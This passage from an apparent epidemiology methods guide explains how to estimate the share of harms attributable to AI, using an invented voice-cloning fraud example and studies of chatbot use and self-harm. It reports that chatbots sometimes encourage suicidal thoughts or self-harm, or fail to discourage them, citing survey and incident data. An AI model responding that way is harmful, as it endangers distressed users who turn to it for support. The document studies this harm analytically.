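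This matters because distressed people may turn to chatbots. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 people are distressed, and that 2% of them harm themselves in a year, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. A chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 60% of the distressed people confide in it, compared with 10% of the others:

| Invented example | People | Cases of self-harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confide in the chatbot | 15,000 | 129 | 0.86% |
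| Do not | 85,000 | 161 | 0.19% |

The harmless chatbot appears to have a relative risk of 4.5 and a PAF of 35%.

There is some evidence of this pattern. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Those who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more. But greater chatbot use also predicted greater loneliness later, on a single-question measure of isolation, so both explanations may be partly right. A longitudinal study cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI.

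The usual remedy is to compare users and non-users who were equally distressed before the users started using the chatbot. Adjusting for distress measured later could remove part of the chatbot's effect from the estimate.

Chat logs collected only from harmed people don't help with this comparison. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and excludes any that showed no sign of delusions. Such logs can show how conversations go wrong, but not how often similar conversations end without harm.

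Reverse causation can occur in fraud cases too. Someone who receives a suspicious call may ask a chatbot whether it is genuine and pay anyway. The logs would show chatbot use just before the loss, even though the fraud attempt prompted that use.

### Case-crossover studies

A case-crossover study needs data only on people who came to harm. It compares each person's exposure just before the harm with their own exposure at another time. As *The case-crossover design via penalized regression* explains, fixed traits such as personality can't confound this comparison, even if they are unmeasured.

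The best-known example concerns phones and driving. McEvoy, Stevenson and colleagues studied 456 drivers in Perth, Australia, using interviews and phone company records, in *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance*. They compared phone use just before the crash with use on trips at the same time of day in the previous week. Drivers using a phone were four times as likely to have a crash that injured them, according to *1st Evidence of Effects of Cell Phone Use on Injury Crashes*, a press release from IIHS, an American road safety institute. Chatbot logs record the time of every message, so they could be used in the same way as the phone records.

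Only people whose exposure differed between the two periods affect the result. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide* (Björkenstam, Möller and colleagues, 2013) examined 5,913 suicides in Sweden and identified people who had started an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, in the 28 days before they died or in the same 28 days a year earlier. Of the women, 59 had started only in the later period and 22 only in the earlier one, which gives an odds ratio of 59/22, or 2.7. For men the reported ratio is 4.3, but the counts in the paper's abstract, text and tables disagree and imply ratios between 3.2 and 4.1.

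A study like this can supply both factors in Miettinen's form. For men and women together, the odds ratio was 3.7, and 228 of the 5,913 people, or 3.9%, had recently started an SSRI. If the whole association were causal, the PAF would be 3.9% × (1 − 1/3.7), or 2.8%. This estimate would cover only the first four weeks of treatment and exclude any suicides that treatment prevented later.

The association is probably not all causal. Doctors prescribe antidepressants when depression gets worse, and worsening depression itself raises the risk of suicide. Björkenstam and colleagues call this their main limitation. As a check, they repeated the analysis with an older type of antidepressant that they thought less likely to cause agitation, and found an odds ratio of 2.0. If the 2.0 were due entirely to worsening depression, and depression affected the SSRI result equally, the causal ratio would be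 3.7/2.0, or 1.85, and the PAF 1.8%. But the interval for the older drugs ran from 0.75 to 5.3, which is too wide to show how much of the association is causal.

A person may start talking to a chatbot because their distress is rising, just as a patient may start a drug because they are already ill. An analyst could check for this by comparing chatbot use with helpline calls or web searches for support. If these also became much more common just before the harm, rising distress would be a likely explanation for the increase in chatbot use.

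According to *Risk Factors for Road-Traffic Injuries Associated with E-Bike*, the design also requires that the exposure vary over time and that its effect be brief and not accumulate. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day provides no contrast between periods, and the design doesn't suit a dependence that builds up over months.

The comparison also assumes that exposure has no general trend, as *Acute Flares of Knee Osteoarthritis (the ACT-FLARE Study)* states. Chatbot use has grown far too fast to meet this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, so use would be lower among almost everyone in a control period one year earlier. The case-time-control design, described in *Medication safety research by observational study design*, corrects for this by making the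 same comparison among people who were not harmed. In an invented study, 60 victims used a chatbot only in the week before the harm and 40 only in a week one year earlier, a ratio of 1.5. Among unharmed people, the numbers over the same dates are 50 and 40, a ratio of 1.25. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, which lowers the attributable fraction among the exposed from 33% to 17%.

### Using details of the cases to limit bias

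Hidden bias is easier to detect if the exposure should cause some kinds of case but not others. *Using Case Description Information to Reduce Sensitivity to Bias* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to alcohol and breast cancer. Alcohol may cause breast cancer partly by raising hormone levels, which should affect only tumours that respond to hormones.

One study matched 4,046 women with invasive breast cancer to 4,046 without it. Ignoring tumour type and assuming no hidden bias, it found with 95% confidence that heavy drinking caused at least 16.5% of the cases among heavy drinkers. A hidden factor could explain the association away if it raised one woman's odds of drinking heavily to more than 1.22 times those of her matched counterpart.

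Heavy drinking had an odds ratio of 2.0 for hormone-sensitive tumours and 0.71 for the rest. When Chen and colleagues tested the two types separately and combined the results, the evidence for an effect would hold despite hidden bias of up to a factor of 1.40. The method can mislead if drinking changes a tumour's type without causing the tumour. Allowing for a 10% shift in type reduced the tolerated bias to between 1.18 and 1.28, depending on how they combined the results, and one version tolerated less bias than an analysis that ignored tumour type.

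A fraud analyst could separate frauds in which the caller posed as a relative from those in which he posed as a bank official. A cloned voice should matter only in the first kind. If people whose recordings are easy to find online lose more money to both kinds, offenders are probably choosing them for some other reason, such as wealth. This comparison also calls for caution, because cloning might lead an offender to pose as a relative instead of a bank official without adding a victim.

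Doubts that remain after such checks belong in the prior for the attributable fraction. Oganisian treats unmeasured confounding as another unknown with its own prior. If a study's estimated relative risk is 3, and the analyst believes hidden factors may have inflated it by up to a factor of two, the causal relative risk lies between 1.5 and 3, and the attributable fraction among the exposed is between 33% and 67%.

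### Finishing the fraud example

In the invented file of 10,000 fraud complaints, voice cloning accounts for 9.3% of records after correction for the classifier's errors, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The analyst needs two more inputs, also invented:

- **Reporting ratio:** a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a 95% range of 0.5 to 2. She does not know whether victims of cloned voices complain more or less often than others.
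- **Attributable fraction among the exposed:** a Beta(4, 4) prior, which is centred on 50% and has a 95% range of about 18% to 82%. This corresponds to a relative risk between 1.2 and 5.4. No trial or cohort supports it. It is her judgement of how many victims would have paid without cloning, allowing for offenders who would have switched to other methods.

The calculation combines them by simulation:

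1. Draw a corrected share of complaints.
2. Convert it to odds, divide by a draw of the reporting ratio, and convert back to a share of all incidents.
3. Draw an attributable fraction among the exposed.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 to get a PAF.
5. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

One draw might combine a share of 10%, a reporting ratio of 1.4 and an attributable fraction of 60%. A 10% share has odds of 1/9, or 0.111. Dividing by 1.4 gives odds of 0.079, which is a share of 7.4%. The PAF is then 7.4% × 0.6, or 4.4%.

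Across all draws, the AI-linked share of incidents has a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 18%. The PAF has a median of about 4.5%, a mean of about 4.9% and an interval of about 1.4% to 11%. A log-normal shortcut gives a PAF interval of 1.6% to 12%.

Because the calculation multiplies uncertain factors, their contributions are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where the variances add up:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the total |
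|---|---|---|
| Attributable fraction among the exposed | 0.151 | 54% |
| Reporting ratio | 0.103 | 37% |
| Classifier and sampling | 0.024 | 8% |

The classifier, which took most of the work, contributes least. Varying the inputs one at a time shows what this means for the result:

| Change to the assumptions | Median PAF | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 1.4% to 11% |
| Share of complaints known exactly | 4.5% | 1.4% to 10% |
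| Reporting ratio known to be 1 | 4.6% | 1.7% to 8.4% |
| Attributable fraction known to be 40% to 60% | 4.7% | 2.2% to 9.3% |
| Reporting ratio centred on 2 (range 1 to 4) | 2.4% | 0.7% to 6% |
| Flat prior for the attributable fraction | 4.4% | 0.2% to 13% |
| Cloning usually decisive, Beta(8, 2) | 7.4% | 3.3% to 15% |
| Cloning seldom decisive, Beta(2, 8) | 1.6% | 0.2% to 6% |

Labelling thousands more complaints would hardly narrow the interval. An audit of unreported frauds, or a study of how often frauds that used cloning would have failed without it, would help more. The last three rows use the same complaints and the same reporting ratio, but their medians range from 1.6% to 7.4%.

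The simulation also draws the three inputs independently. If people fooled by a perfect clone never suspect AI and are too ashamed to complain, the unreported cases may be the ones in which cloning mattered most. The attributable fraction must cover unreported AI-linked incidents too, so an estimate based only on complainants could be too low.

### A real case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database as part of a study of how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when Americans seek support. They found twelve matching entries for 2025 and two for 2024.

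The twelve entries aren't comparable, because six concern individual people, three are safety tests in which researchers provoked the responses, and three are broader stories. Two of the broader stories account for nearly all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations that the twelve entries represent. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and broader stories left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

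Mengesha and colleagues therefore built a separate estimate from usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this figure to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots, then multiplied the result by the share of responses that OpenAI's tests rated undesirable. They put that share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

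| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The trend is more credible than the totals. If the true figure were 0.05% of users instead of 0.15%, both totals would fall by two thirds but the ratio between them would stay at 1.7. The 60% comes from tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so it is probably too high for ordinary ones. This matters less for the trend if the overstatement is similar in both years, but errors that change over time can distort it. For example, the estimate for 2025 depends more on the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years.

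Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the data can't support a classification. They drew the errors for 2024 and 2025 independently, although both years rely on the same 0.15% figure. This probably makes the trend look less certain than it is.

None of this gives a PAF for suicide, because the harm being counted is a chatbot's response. That can't occur without a chatbot, so the AI-linked share is 100% by definition. To calculate a PAF for suicide, we would first need to know how many of the roughly 49,000 Americans who die by suicide each year had a harmful chatbot conversation shortly before. We can't get that number from the 4 million harmful conversations, because one person may have many of them and the great majority of conversations are not followed by a death. We can't get it from the six individual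 entries either, because they include cases of self-harm and suicidal thoughts and cover only people whose stories reached the database.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of those who died had had such a conversation. The PAF could then be at most 5%, or about 2,450 deaths a year. It could be anywhere below that limit, and could even be negative if chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

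Survey data on exposure aren't enough to estimate the PAF, which also depends on the relative risk. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. With 14.7% exposed, Levin's formula gives a PAF for self-harm of 1.4% if the relative risk is 1.1 and 13% if it is 2. Adolescents who already think about self-harm are also more likely to raise the subject with a chatbot, so an unadjusted comparison of exposed and unexposed adolescents would exaggerate the relative risk.

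### What to report, and when to decline

*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical research, asks authors for enough detail to let others judge whether the methods could give reliable answers. For a PAF based on incident records, that means at least the following:

| What to state | In the invented fraud example |
|---|---|
| The harm, population and period | Adults who lose money in a given year to a caller posing as a relative or friend |
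| The exposure and the world without it | A synthetic imitation of a real person's voice; no voice cloning at all, with offenders free to use other methods |
| The records and the raw count | 1,200 of 10,000 complaints flagged |
| The classifier's error rates and their source | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95%, from 600 labelled complaints |
| The reporting ratio and its source | 0.5 to 2, from judgement |
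| The attributable fraction among the exposed and its source | 18% to 82%, from judgement |
| The AI-linked share of incidents | 4.5% to 18% |
| The PAF and how it changes with other priors | 1.4% to 11%; medians from 1.6% to 7.4% |

The two "from judgement" entries need to appear wherever the PAF does, including in the summary. They account for about nine tenths of the variance, on the logarithmic scale, of the 1.4% to 11% interval, which readers could otherwise mistake for a measurement.

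Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or if experts can't agree on a range. Their program also does not report a trend from database counts if either period has fewer than three full matches. The self-harm study had only two for 2024, so its database counts can't support a trend under this rule.

The two-orders-of-magnitude rule is too lenient for a PAF, which can't exceed 100%. An interval from 1% to 90% would pass, although it would be useless for almost any decision. An analyst should decline to give a PAF in any of these situations:

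- The records contain only AI incidents, or the definition of the harm already includes AI.
- Nobody has specified what would replace the AI system.
- The flagged share is so close to the false-positive rate that the AI-linked share could be zero, and the decision depends on whether it is.
- The only basis for the relative risk is a prior, and reasonable priors would lead to different decisions.

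In the fraud example, a regulator who would act at 5% but not at 2% shouldn't rely on the median of 4.5%, because a different reasonable prior gives 1.6%. An analyst who declines to give a PAF for this reason can still report that AI was involved in about 4.5% to 18% of incidents, and that the PAF is therefore unlikely to exceed 18%. For suicide, she can't yet give a useful upper limit, and she should say that the missing figure is the proportion of people who died by suicide who had discussed it with a chatbot beforehand.
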